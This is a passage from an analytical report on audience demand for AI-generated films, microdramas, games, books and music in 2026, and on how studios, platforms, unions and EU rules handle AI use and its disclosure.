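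There is no sign yet that many people are replacing streaming with song generators. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) found that audio streams worldwide grew by 9.8% in the first half of 2026. Growth was slower in the United States in 2025, at 4.6%, but most people there who are likely to subscribe already have. Streaming might still have grown faster without song generators, and these totals can't show whether it would have. Generators could also increase streaming. For example, someone who has tried to write a soul song might listen to Aretha Franklin to hear how she did it.

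## What audiences watch, play and read

Ticket sales for AI-generated films are a much stricter test of demand than music streams are. A filmgoer has to choose the film, pay for it and sit through it, whereas a song in a playlist costs a subscriber nothing extra and lasts only a few minutes. Only a few fully AI-generated features have reached cinemas. There is far more data on short serial dramas, games and books, although much of it is easy to misread.

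### AI-generated features in cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science fiction film about ancient relics, opened in China on 23 October 2026. AI generated all the actors, voices and backdrops, but its producer, Bona Film Group, says that nearly 100 people worked on it for more than two years and that it cost over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the first day, according to The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026), so audiences could easily have seen it.

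Hardly anyone went to see China's first AI feature, *三星堆：未来往事*. On the third day, the average screening had 1.1 viewers and filled 1.1% of its seats, as 秋白 (2026) reports in *国内AI龙标电影《三星堆：未来往事》遇冷 3天票房115万*. After 11 days the film had taken about 1.68 million yuan ($253,000). Lang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* that the most optimistic forecast for its whole run was 3.07 million yuan, less than a third of its cost.

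Too few people saw the film for bad word of mouth to explain its weak opening. Most people stayed away because of what they knew beforehand, and much of the publicity was about the film being China's first AI feature. This is good evidence that the novelty of AI didn't sell tickets, but weaker evidence that AI put people off, since they might have ignored the same film if human animators had made it.

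*China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (Lang, 2026) contrasts the AI feature with *Niu Lai*, a crude animated film that director Xin Yumeng made with his mother on a tiny budget.

| | *Sanxingdui* | *Niu Lai* |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 23 October 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Early takings | 1.68 million yuan in 11 days | 7,700 yuan in 10 days |
| Takings by late October or early November | 1.68 million yuan | 64.29 million yuan |

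*Niu Lai*'s far higher total is weak evidence that audiences prefer human work, because the AI film had earned more than 200 times as much at the same stage of its release. *Niu Lai*'s earnings rose later because clips of its stiff animation spread online and people went to laugh at it together. Many also found the mother and son who made it endearing, which may be one advantage of having human makers. Lang does not treat the two films as a test of attitudes to AI, and one film of each kind would be too few for such a test.

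Takings for the American film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* cannot yet show how many people want to see it, because it has only just opened. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), about 31 people made it, using generative AI for every image, and it began showing in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. This short run is meant to make the film eligible for awards, and Brooks (2026), in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, reports that large cinema chains will show it from late January.

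Its director, Zack London, already has an audience for his AI videos on the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin. Cheng (2026) reports in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* that the film's backers hope to draw on that audience. *Sanxingdui*, which grew out of a free AI short drama with nearly 200 million views, is a discouraging precedent. At about 30 yuan a ticket, the film drew roughly 56,000 customers in its first 11 days, or one for every 3,600 views of the drama.

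### Why a feature film is a harder test than a picture

A customer of a stock-image site can look at twenty pictures and license the best one, so the faults in the other nineteen don't matter. A cinema audience sees every shot. The leading video models of 2026 generate only 8 to 30 seconds at a time, according to 孔 (2026), in *上映3日仅收获百万票房，首部AI院线电影为何遇冷？*, so a feature consists of hundreds of separate clips. A 100-minute film made from 15-second clips needs 400. If each clip had a 99% chance of looking right, the chance that all of them did would be:

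0.99^400 ≈ 1.8%

The average film would contain four visibly faulty clips. A studio can regenerate a clip, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and some faults appear only when the clips are put together. For example, a coat or a lamp may change slightly from shot to shot until it looks quite different.

In *Sanxingdui*, the characters decide to visit a snowy mountain and are there in the next shot. They survive an avalanche and immediately appear at the entrance to some ruins. 孔 attributes such gaps to the models' difficulty with long continuous action. Other problems, such as a pharaoh who speaks fluent Chinese when an ancient Chinese king reaches Egypt, have little to do with the technology.

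Price also matters. Iris Yang, who saw the film at a free preview, told the news agency AFP that she wouldn't have paid for a ticket, but might pay to see an AI film that could match *Avatar*. Someone bored by a free drama on their phone can stop watching after ten seconds, but a cinemagoer has already bought a ticket and set aside an evening.

A fully AI-generated film also usually has no stars to attract an audience. Some Chinese producers of AI dramas now license the faces of real performers, such as the Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng. An actor says in *商业秘密｜AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026) that producers prefer famous performers because their names help with publicity. Better generators would fix visual errors such as a changing coat, but they would not make an invented actor famous.

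### What a fair comparison would require

Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film, says in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) that the public accepts AI in short films but is highly sceptical of it in major features. He may be right, but this one film's failure is weak evidence. If, say, 90 out of 100 low-budget science fiction films with unknown casts lose money, one made with AI would probably lose money even if nobody cared how it was made. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results of *Ice Cream Man* and *Cliff Booth*, which used AI for only some of their footage.

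Researchers could compare a group of feature films made with AI with human-made ones of the same genre, released at the same time of year on as many screens, with equally unknown casts and similar advertising. They would also have to decide whether to match budgets, since AI might let a studio make a battle scene for $100,000 that would otherwise cost $5 million. Comparing films with equal budgets would show whether AI is a good investment, but comparing films that look equally impressive would come closer to showing whether audiences penalise AI.

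An experiment with one film would isolate that penalty better. A distributor could mention AI prominently on the posters in half of a group of similar cities and only in the small print in the others. If the cities with the prominent mention sold 800 tickets for every 1,000 sold in the others, drawing attention to AI would have reduced ticket sales by a fifth. The distributor would need many cities, because with only two, a local festival or a rainy weekend could easily produce a difference of that size.

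Rosen thinks AI feature films may do better on streaming services, where ticket prices aren't a problem. But the success of series and films that use AI for only some shots is a poor guide to whether audiences accept it. Ben Affleck said he had used AI for "lots of things" in *Animals*, a thriller Netflix released in October 2026, but he was hesitant to say what they were. Viewers couldn't know which shots to object to, so even a large audience for the film wouldn't show that they had accepted AI.

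### AI short dramas in China

Microdramas are serials made for phones, often with dozens of episodes lasting a minute or two each. Ganglani reports that AI generated more than 95% of the about 120,000 released in China in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none a year earlier, and that one can now cost as little as $3,000 to make.

AI dramas received more than 200 billion views in September 2026 on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. The data company DataEye estimates that they had more than 600 million users in China in the first half of the year. With 600 million viewers, 200 billion views would be about 330 each in a month, or 11 a day. Some views probably last only seconds, and producers buy advertising to attract viewers. But even if half the views were accidental, the other 100 billion would be too many to explain by curiosity.

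Many of these viewers must know they are watching AI, because some of the biggest hits have "AI" in their titles. One is *斩仙台真人AI版*, whose title ends with "live-action AI version". It had 1.24 billion views by April 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *我们盘点了半年数据，发现22万部AI短剧，播放量破亿的不到千分之五* (2026). If each episode's views are counted separately, that is about 16 million views for each of its 78 episodes.

Most AI dramas do far worse. The table uses DataEye's figures for the 221,900 that appeared in the first half of 2026.

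| Views | AI dramas reaching it | Share | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | more than 12,000 | 5.8% | 17 |
| 50 million, an assumed break-even point | fewer than 2,900 | under 1.3% | 77 |
| More than 100 million | 1,055 | 0.47% | 210 |

As with AI songs, this doesn't mean that audiences rejected the rest. More than 1,200 new AI dramas appeared each day, so most people never came across most of them. Other companies also copy a successful story's plot with new names, which splits the audience.

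Whether a drama breaks even depends on how much platforms pay per view as well as how many people watch. A producer told 乐 and colleagues that 10,000 views of an ordinary drama used to earn 800 yuan or more but might now earn only 100. At those rates, 10 million views used to earn at least 800,000 yuan and might now earn only 100,000. An animated AI drama costs between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan, so 10 million views, once enough for a large profit, may no longer cover its costs.

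Live-action dramas have drawn far more views than AI ones, though the gap has probably narrowed. Around the Spring Festival in February 2026, companies released 50 AI dramas for every live-action one, but the live-action dramas had 25 times as many views in total, or 1,250 times as many per title. In mid-March, live-action dramas held all ten places on the popularity chart of Hongguo, a leading short-drama app. By 20 July, they held four.

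Those four places are still impressive, because producers released only 1,629 live-action dramas in June, compared with an average of about 37,000 AI ones a month. Very roughly, a new live-action drama was 15 times as likely to reach the top ten as an AI one. Some of that advantage comes from higher budgets, which can exceed a million yuan for a good live-action drama, so the ratio doesn't measure a preference for human actors.

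Surveys of people who watch these dramas are much more favourable than American polls about AI in general. In a survey by one overseas platform, 89% of users wanted more AI-generated series and only 2% rejected them completely. But people who dislike AI series had probably stopped using the platform before the survey. DataEye found that 49% of its respondents said they would pay for fully AI-generated dramas, which may not match what they actually spend. Outside China, downloads of apps for all microdramas, AI-generated or not, rose 79% in the first half of 2026, while spending in them rose only 13%. Audiences for free episodes seem to be growing much faster than the number of people willing to pay.

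### Games that disclose AI

Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* reports disclosures on 20.1% of games released in 2025 and 41.0% of those released so far in 2026. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) puts the share for October 2026 at 49.9%. Developers report their own use, so a game without a disclosure may still contain AI work.

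GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports that games using AI account for 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly releases, but that "almost none of them make money". Other games often fail too. Most games on Steam never have even ten people playing at once, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*.

In November 2026 a statistical analysis found lower sales for games that disclose AI use. Kano (2026), in *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, questions whether the disclosure is the cause, because many of these games already had features associated with poor sales. The analysis also estimated sales from the number of reviews. If players who dislike AI are more likely to write reviews, this method will overestimate the sales of controversial games.

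Cheap games carry an AI disclosure more often than expensive ones, which can create a large gap in sales between games with and without a disclosure even if customers don't care about AI.

| Type of game | Disclose AI | Don't disclose AI | Sales per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a hobbyist | 480 | 320 | $2,000 |
| Made by a studio | 20 | 180 | $100,000 |
| Average sales | $5,920 | $37,280 | |

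Games that disclose AI use earn 84% less on average than games that don't, because hobbyists make almost all of the games that do. Among games from the same type of developer, AI makes no difference to sales.

Steam's figures show signs of this kind of selection. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) notes that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to disclose AI use than others. *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a fifth of the demos at the June 2026 Next Fest, Steam's festival of upcoming games, disclosed AI use. That is about half the rate for all games released so far in 2026. Developers who prepare a demo for a festival are probably more serious about selling their game.

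Comparisons of reviews have similar problems. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that the share of positive reviews was 11.9 percentage points lower for games that disclosed AI than for a comparison group. But the comparison group contained only well-reviewed games, each with at least 80% positive reviews and with a median of 97.8%, so the paper does not interpret the gap as an effect of AI.

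Some players do object to AI in games. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclosed it. Those players may have disliked what they saw, or the label may have led them to attribute their disappointment to AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) notes that players give developers little credit for partial disclosure. If a label mentions only AI audio and players spot AI pictures, they trust the label less.

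A better study would compare games with the same genre, price and number of people waiting to buy them before release. Researchers could also follow games whose developers add a disclosure after release. A fall in sales relative to similar games would be evidence that the disclosure put customers off, unless the developer had added it in response to a scandal that was already hurting sales.

### Successful games criticised for using AI

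Games with limited AI-generated content have sold extremely well. *Arc Raiders*, a shooter released in October 2025, used synthetic speech based on the voices of actors who had agreed to it. The gaming site Eurogamer gave it two stars out of five, partly because of those voices. The game still sold more than 12 million copies by January 2026. Its Steam page disclosed the use of AI, so customers who objected could have found out before they paid.

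*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* is weaker evidence that customers accept AI, because most of them bought the game without hearing that its developers had used AI-generated textures. The French role-playing game had sold five million copies by October 2025 and won the main prize at The Game Awards that December. A few days later, the separate Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from the game over the textures. The developers said these were placeholders that they had removed soon after release.

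Both are AI-assisted games that people admired for other reasons, so their sales don't show that a fully AI-generated game would succeed. The choice of examples is also biased, because journalists investigate the use of AI in famous games but not in games with very few players. A list of AI controversies will therefore contain many successes, while a list of all games that disclose AI will contain many failures.

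*AI as a Democratizing Force* cites an estimate of $660 million for the combined gross sales of Steam games that disclose AI use. That is clearly a real market, but a few popular games could account for most of the sales, and almost all the others could have earned nothing.

### Books

Monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and by then more than half of new titles contained AI text, according to research cited by Dibia. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) that as releases grew, the average new book became less popular with readers, but some books below the top of each category improved.

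These findings are compatible. Suppose publishers release 1,000 books a month and 2% are worth reading, which gives readers 20 good books. If AI raises releases to 3,000 and only 1% are worth reading, the average book is worse but readers have 30 good ones. They benefit only if they can find the extra ten among 2,970 bad ones.

Suspicion of AI doesn't seem to stop a book from selling. In Dibia's study of Amazon bestsellers, books that at least one critical reviewer accused of AI authorship had a median position of 5.5 on their category's list, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The book with the most accusations had an average rating of 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings and reviews. However, Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so a book whose sales had collapsed because of such accusations would not have been in the sample.

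The accusations are also unreliable. One reviewer thought most of a 2018 book was AI-generated, and another compared a 2019 book to text copied from ChatGPT, which didn't exist until 2022.

AI-written fiction can also sell well. In a study Dibia cites, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with large amounts of detected AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from other books. None disclosed the use of AI, so many buyers may not have known about it.

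### Which formats have a real audience

| Format | Results so far | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| AI short dramas in China | 200 billion Douyin views in one month | Real demand for free viewing, concentrated in a few hits |
| Games with limited AI use | Millions of copies sold | Real demand for the games, with AI tolerated by many buyers |
| Steam games that disclose AI | Half of new releases, but few earn much | Mostly supply, with some successes |
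| Books containing AI text | More than half of new releases, with some bestsellers | Mostly supply, plus demand from readers who may not know |
| Fully AI-generated features in cinemas | One failure on wide release in China | Too little data |
| Fully AI-generated films and series on large streaming services | Few informative viewing figures | Too little data |

AI short dramas may have succeeded partly because viewers lost little by watching them. Microdramas already had short scenes, simple plots and mostly unknown actors, and viewers could try a new one for free. Viewers will have to commit much more to see *Gods Don't Give Gifts* when it reaches the large American cinema chains in January. Even if it sells well, that will be partly due to London, whose followers may buy tickets because he made the film.

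## How studios and platforms are responding

Large entertainment companies have to decide how to use AI before anyone has run a good test of what audiences will accept. Some use it where viewers are unlikely to notice, while others release openly AI-generated work. Some license songs or characters for customers to use in their own AI-generated work, and some advertise that they avoid AI. These choices depend on what a company expects its audience to want, as well as on costs, lawsuits and union contracts.

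### AI inside ordinary productions

*Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026 So Far* (Lang, 2026) reports that about 300 Netflix titles used generative AI in the first half of the year, mostly in post-production. The company named only three: the Indian production *Glory*, the Brazilian *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. The tools enlarged crowds and created historical battles and establishing shots, which show where a scene takes place. In National Research Group's survey, viewers accepted AI effects and extras far more readily than an AI main character.

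Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, made in half the time and at half the cost that other methods would have required. He also said that many productions would otherwise have left out such shots because they couldn't afford them. In those cases AI adds to the budget. If a battle scene costs $1 million with conventional effects and $500,000 with AI, a producer who would have cut the scene at the higher price spends an extra $500,000. Netflix would need the scene to attract or keep enough subscribers to justify that expense.

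In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company of about a dozen people founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) describes tools that adjust colours, add effects and reframe shots in an existing film. According to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*, InterPositive's model learns from a production's dailies, the raw footage shot each day. Affleck says in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers* that his team first filmed its own training material on a soundstage and concentrated on filmmaking techniques instead of performances. This approach avoids two common objections to AI, that it uses other people's work without consent and that it replaces actors.

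Netflix also gives its production partners rules for using generative AI. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five conditions:

1. The results do not copy recognisable features of material the production doesn't own.
2. The tools do not store, reuse or train on the production's data.
3. The tools run in a secure business environment where possible.
4. The generated material is temporary and does not appear in the finished work.
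5. AI does not replace performances or union work without consent.

A production that can't confirm all five must ask for guidance. Productions need written approval to put AI material in the finished work or to alter a performance, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, so Netflix should know which of its titles contain AI footage. It may have named so few because it fears disclosure would reduce viewing, or because it thinks subscribers care no more about AI crowds than about crowds made with other effects software.

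### Openly AI-generated work

Netflix is more cautious about work that audiences would recognise as AI-generated. Its job advertisements described a new unit, INKubator, as a "GenAI-native animation studio" for shorts and specials. Lang reports that after press coverage, the company called it an "artist-led animation incubator" that would develop stories from Netflix's existing properties. Netflix also stressed that its main animation studio would keep using traditional methods.

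A short special with famous characters is a safer experiment than a feature like *Sanxingdui*. The new description suggests that Netflix expects some viewers, or the animators it wants to hire, to care who is in charge.

### Licensing characters to fans

In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's video generator Sora use more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* in their videos. The agreement was to last three years and included a $1 billion investment by Disney in OpenAI, according to Videomaker's *Disney exits $1 billion deal after OpenAI announces the end of Sora* (2026). Disney planned to show a selection of the videos on Disney+. It seems to have expected many fans to want to make their own stories about its characters.

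The deal ended before anyone could test that expectation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026, six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI announced it would discontinue the generator. The end of the deal is therefore weak evidence about Disney's fans, though OpenAI might have kept Sora if it had been more popular. The deal also doesn't show what the characters were worth in cash, because OpenAI was to pay in warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price.

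In a statement quoted in Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End* (2026), Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms but did not name a replacement for Sora. Disney has also opposed unlicensed use of its characters, and in June 2025 it and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney for copyright infringement.

Other studios made deals with video-model companies to help their own staff. Lionsgate agreed in 2024 to let Runway train a custom model on its film library, and AMC Networks agreed in 2025 to use Runway's tools for marketing images and planning shots. These deals suggest the studios hoped to save money, but not that they expected audiences to want AI-generated films.

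### Music labels and song generators

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio for training song generators on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio and formed a partnership with it in October 2025, and Warner did the same with both Udio and Suno in November. All three record companies also licensed music to Klay, a start-up building a service to let listeners rework existing songs.

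The deals differ in what users can do with the songs they make. Udio stopped downloads and planned a licensed service in which songs would stay on its own site. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026, end downloads for free users and limit them for paying users. A song that stays inside a generator can't take a share of the royalty pool on Spotify or Deezer, so labels can earn money from people who enjoy making songs without adding competition for their own artists. Suno's deal protects the royalty pool less because paying users can still download some songs.

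Suno's revenue gives labels good reason to expect people to want to make songs with AI. But a label might also settle to be compensated for past copying, even if it expected few people to use the new service. The licences only partly address the objection about consent, since labels often own recordings by musicians who oppose AI. Warner's artists could choose whether to let Suno's users imitate their voices, but a musician who refused could still object to her label working with Suno.

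### How streaming services treat AI tracks

Some services look for AI music themselves, while others rely on uploaders to disclose it. The table lists policies announced between 2024 and 2026.

| Service | Identification | Recommendations and removal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Detects and labels fully AI-generated tracks | Keeps them out of recommendations | Pays nothing for fraudulent plays |
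| Spotify | Shows AI use in the credits if the artist or label reports it | Stops recommending spam and removes unauthorised voice imitations | Pays for genuine plays, subject to a minimum number |
| YouTube | Requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI material | Lets musicians' representatives request removal of voice imitations | Denies advertising income to mass-produced, repetitive videos |
| Bandcamp | Relies partly on reports from users | Bans music made wholly or largely with AI | Not applicable |

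Spotify mainly acts against spam and impersonation. It said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. Musicians who openly use a generator can still appear in its recommendations. Deezer's software labels and demotes every fully AI-generated track it finds, whether or not the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Wendel reports that Deezer had kept more than 42 million tracks out of recommendations by August 2026.

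Deezer's planned switch would also remove AI tracks, albums and artists from search results for listeners who turn it on, and they could turn it off at any time. It would cover only fully AI-generated music, so someone who objects to human singers using AI to write lyrics would still find those singers' songs.

Excluding AI music costs Deezer little, because genuine listening to it probably makes up less than 1% of streams. The policy may attract customers from larger competitors, and Deezer now sells its detection technology to other companies. Deezer has been slower to remove AI music altogether or stop paying for it, and says these steps would need careful consideration.

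### Advertising the absence of AI

Some companies try to use the human premium as a selling point. In November 2025 the American radio company iHeartMedia began using the slogan "Guaranteed Human" and promised not to use AI-generated presenters. The credits of Apple's series *Pluribus*, which began the same month, state that humans made the show. Bandcamp announced its ban in January 2026.

Bandcamp has an unusually good reason to expect its customers to care whether a person made the music. They buy albums and merchandise directly from musicians, often to support them, whereas someone who puts on a streaming playlist while cooking may not know who is singing. A company that wasn't planning to use AI gives up almost nothing by promising not to. These campaigns therefore show that some firms expect human authorship to help sales, but not how much extra anyone will pay for it.

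### Union agreements and award rules

Hollywood's actors and writers both approved four-year agreements in 2026. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voting members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, backed theirs. The actors' agreement covers digital replicas, which copy a particular performer, and "synthetics", which are AI-generated characters that look like real actors but don't resemble any identifiable person.

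Studios must notify the actors' union and bargain with it before using an AI-generated performer in a human role. Under the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the AI performer must bring "significant additional value" beyond what a digital replica could offer. A producer therefore can't justify an AI stunt performer just by saying the stunt is dangerous, because a digital replica of a paid actor could perform the same stunt.

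Before the talks, SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studios that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. If an actor cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer cost $1,000, the payment would have raised that $1,000 to $11,000 and removed the saving. The studios rejected the idea, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Under the final agreement, the cost of using a synthetic performer is uncertain. The union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and an arbitrator could award more than the missing wage. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so nobody knows how strict the test will be.

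The agreement also restricts replicas of real actors:

- **Scans:** A replica made from ordinary film footage now has the same protection as one made by scanning the actor.
- **Pay:** A studio that uses a replica an actor already owns must pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them.
- **Dubbing:** Studios will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language, for films and series that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.
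- **Strikes:** Studios can't use replicas to replace striking actors where the use requires consent.

The union can also ask to discuss terms for microdramas if a major studio begins making more than experimental ones.

Writers approved a new contract with the studios by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). It keeps the protections they won in 2023. Under those protections, studios must tell writers when material they receive is AI-generated and can't force them to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* adds that a studio must notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial generator. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but isn't guaranteed any.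 The actors won a similar right.

The Oscars give studios another reason to use human actors and writers. For films released in 2026, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and writing awards to human-authored screenplays. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences can ask for more information about a film's use of AI. MWN Lifestyle notes that films may still use generative tools for effects, editing and other technical work.

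These rules make it harder to infer demand from what studios release. If American studios make few films with AI leads before the actors' agreement expires in 2030, the reason could be the cost of arbitration or the hope of winning an Oscar, even if audiences would have bought tickets.

### When honest disclosure loses money

Suppose a studio uses AI in a film that would earn $10 million if nobody thought about AI. A disclosure label would reduce sales by 5%, or $500,000. If the studio stays silent and viewers find out, sales fall by 15%, or $1.5 million, because some people also resent the concealment. The studio does better by disclosing only if:

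chance of discovery × loss if discovered > loss from the label

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss from silence | Loss from disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| 33% | $500,000 | $500,000 | About equal |
| 60% | $900,000 | $500,000 | Disclosure |

If hidden AI use has a 10% chance of being discovered, a studio that discloses its use of AI expects to earn $350,000 less than a competitor that releases the same film without disclosing it. Over several films, the honest studio may run out of money or start hiding its use of AI.

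Mandatory labels change a studio's decision about disclosure only if regulators enforce them. A $2 million fine would raise the loss from discovery to $3.5 million, so disclosure would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed about 14%. Better detection raises that chance. Even without a fine, if damage to the studio's reputation would cost it another $1 million on its next films, the threshold would fall from 33% to 20%. But a fraudster who uploads songs under 10,000 invented names has no reputation to lose, so detection matters more on streaming services than in Hollywood.

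An AI label may also cost a firm almost no revenue. Labels lower ratings by a few percent in many experiments, but naming the designer of a computer game made no measurable difference to what people paid for it. *Arc Raiders* sold millions of copies with a disclosure. When a label doesn't change what customers buy or pay, a firm gains little by hiding its use of AI and can avoid a scandal by disclosing it.

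When some studios disclose their use of AI, they also affect how much audiences can trust unlabelled films. If 50 of 100 films are made with AI and only ten of those are labelled, 40 of the 90 unlabelled films, or 44%, still contain AI. If 45 are labelled, only five of the 55 unlabelled films do, or 9%. This helps human filmmakers, because audiences have less reason to suspect them. It also helps studios that don't label their AI films, because viewers now assume those films are human-made. Honest labelling by some studios therefore makes it more rewarding for others to hide their use of AI, unless detection also improves.

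Firms that don't use AI could solve part of the problem by proving that they don't. If proof were cheap and reliable, nearly all of them would provide it, and audiences could infer that an uncertified film probably used AI. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if anyone can put "made by humans" in the credits without being checked, or if proof costs more than the extra amount audiences will pay for human-made work. It also works badly for AI-assisted films. A director who used AI only to remove a parked car from one shot couldn't claim to have avoided AI, but viewers might treat the missing certificate as a sign that she had used AI to generate the actors.

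### Disclosure rules in the European Union

The EU now requires disclosure in some cases. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, although a separate law postponed other deadlines in the Act. Companies that provide generators must put machine-readable marks in their output. That duty began on 2 December for systems already on the market. The marks could help a streaming service find AI tracks, but listeners can't see or hear them.

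People and companies that use AI professionally must also visibly or audibly disclose deep fakes. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, the term includes realistic people, places and events that could plausibly exist, if the audience might wrongly take them to be authentic. An AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count because nobody would believe it, but a realistic AI actor can be a deep fake without resembling any real person.

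The table compares the guidelines with American viewers' answers in National Research Group's survey.

| Use in a film | Viewers who found it unacceptable | Does the EU require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays a main character | 64% | Generally yes, if the character looks real |
| AI writes the script | 58% | Apparently not |
| AI replicates a dead actor's or celebrity's voice | 51% | Generally yes |
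| AI alters an actor's age or face | 44% | Yes for de-aging, which makes an actor look younger |
| AI creates special effects | 26% | Generally not |

The law mostly covers the uses that bother viewers, but scripts are an important exception. Its rule for AI-generated text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and the guidelines specifically exclude fantasy novels, so the rule doesn't help readers who object to AI-written fiction. Whether a scene needs disclosure can also depend on its genre. An AI-generated battlefield behind real actors in a drama generally doesn't need it, but an AI-generated battle in a documentary might, because viewers could think it shows the event as it happened.

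The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose a deep fake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission applies this to films with de-aged or digitally recreated actors and to AI music that resembles the style of existing artists. Viewers must receive the information by the time they first see the material, so a notice only in the end credits seems too late. A short line before the film might be enough, but viewers could easily miss it, as many apparently missed the notice in Coca-Cola's 2024 advertisement.

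The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code that gives companies a recognised way to comply with EU labelling rules. Creatives Unite's *Brussels Tightens AI Labelling Rules as Deadline Looms for Tech Industry* reports that a late draft of the code dropped the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. If labels don't make that distinction, a film with one de-aged actor could carry the same notice as a film with no human actors.

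According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be €30 million for a company with sales of €1 billion. National authorities handle most enforcement. The rules don't require labels for material generated before 2 August 2026. They also exempt personal use, so a father who makes a song about his daughter's hamster doesn't have to label it. If he regularly earned money from such songs, he would count as a professional and have to disclose any deep fakes in them.

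## How independent creators are responding

Studios can use AI to cut part of a large budget, but independent creators often have no budget to cut, so AI mainly lets them add things they could never have afforded, such as a string section on a song or an animated trailer for a comic. But a creator's income may depend on a few hundred people who feel they know her, and the dispute over Hank Green showed that devoted followers can object even to AI that never appears on screen.

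Many creators earn very little from their work. In *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era*, de Rijk and Prey (2026) surveyed 1,198 current, former and aspiring professional musicians in five countries. In the previous year, 26% had earned nothing from music and another 29% had earned less than €1,000. A musician who can't afford to hire a string section can still pay $10 a month for a song generator.

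### How many creators use AI

Surveys of creators show very different rates of AI use, largely because they reach different people. LANDR, a music company that sells AI tools, surveyed more than 1,200 music makers and found that 87% used AI somewhere in their work (Rowland, 2025, *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI*). Moises, an AI music app, found that 67% of 1,525 musicians had used AI, but about 80% of those surveyed were Moises users (*Tools, not tricks*, 2026). By contrast, 85% of the 378 professional visual artists surveyed by Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*) never used generative AI. The researchers found most of these artists through online communities and the first author's social network, and they warn that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to take part.

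Creators who use AI mostly use it for part of the work. In Moises' survey, 71% of AI users used it to split recordings into separate vocals and instruments, while 24% generated full songs. *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) reports that almost 60% of 1,792 surveyed creators were happy to use AI assistance, but only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable. Audiences draw a similar distinction between AI-assisted and fully AI-generated work.

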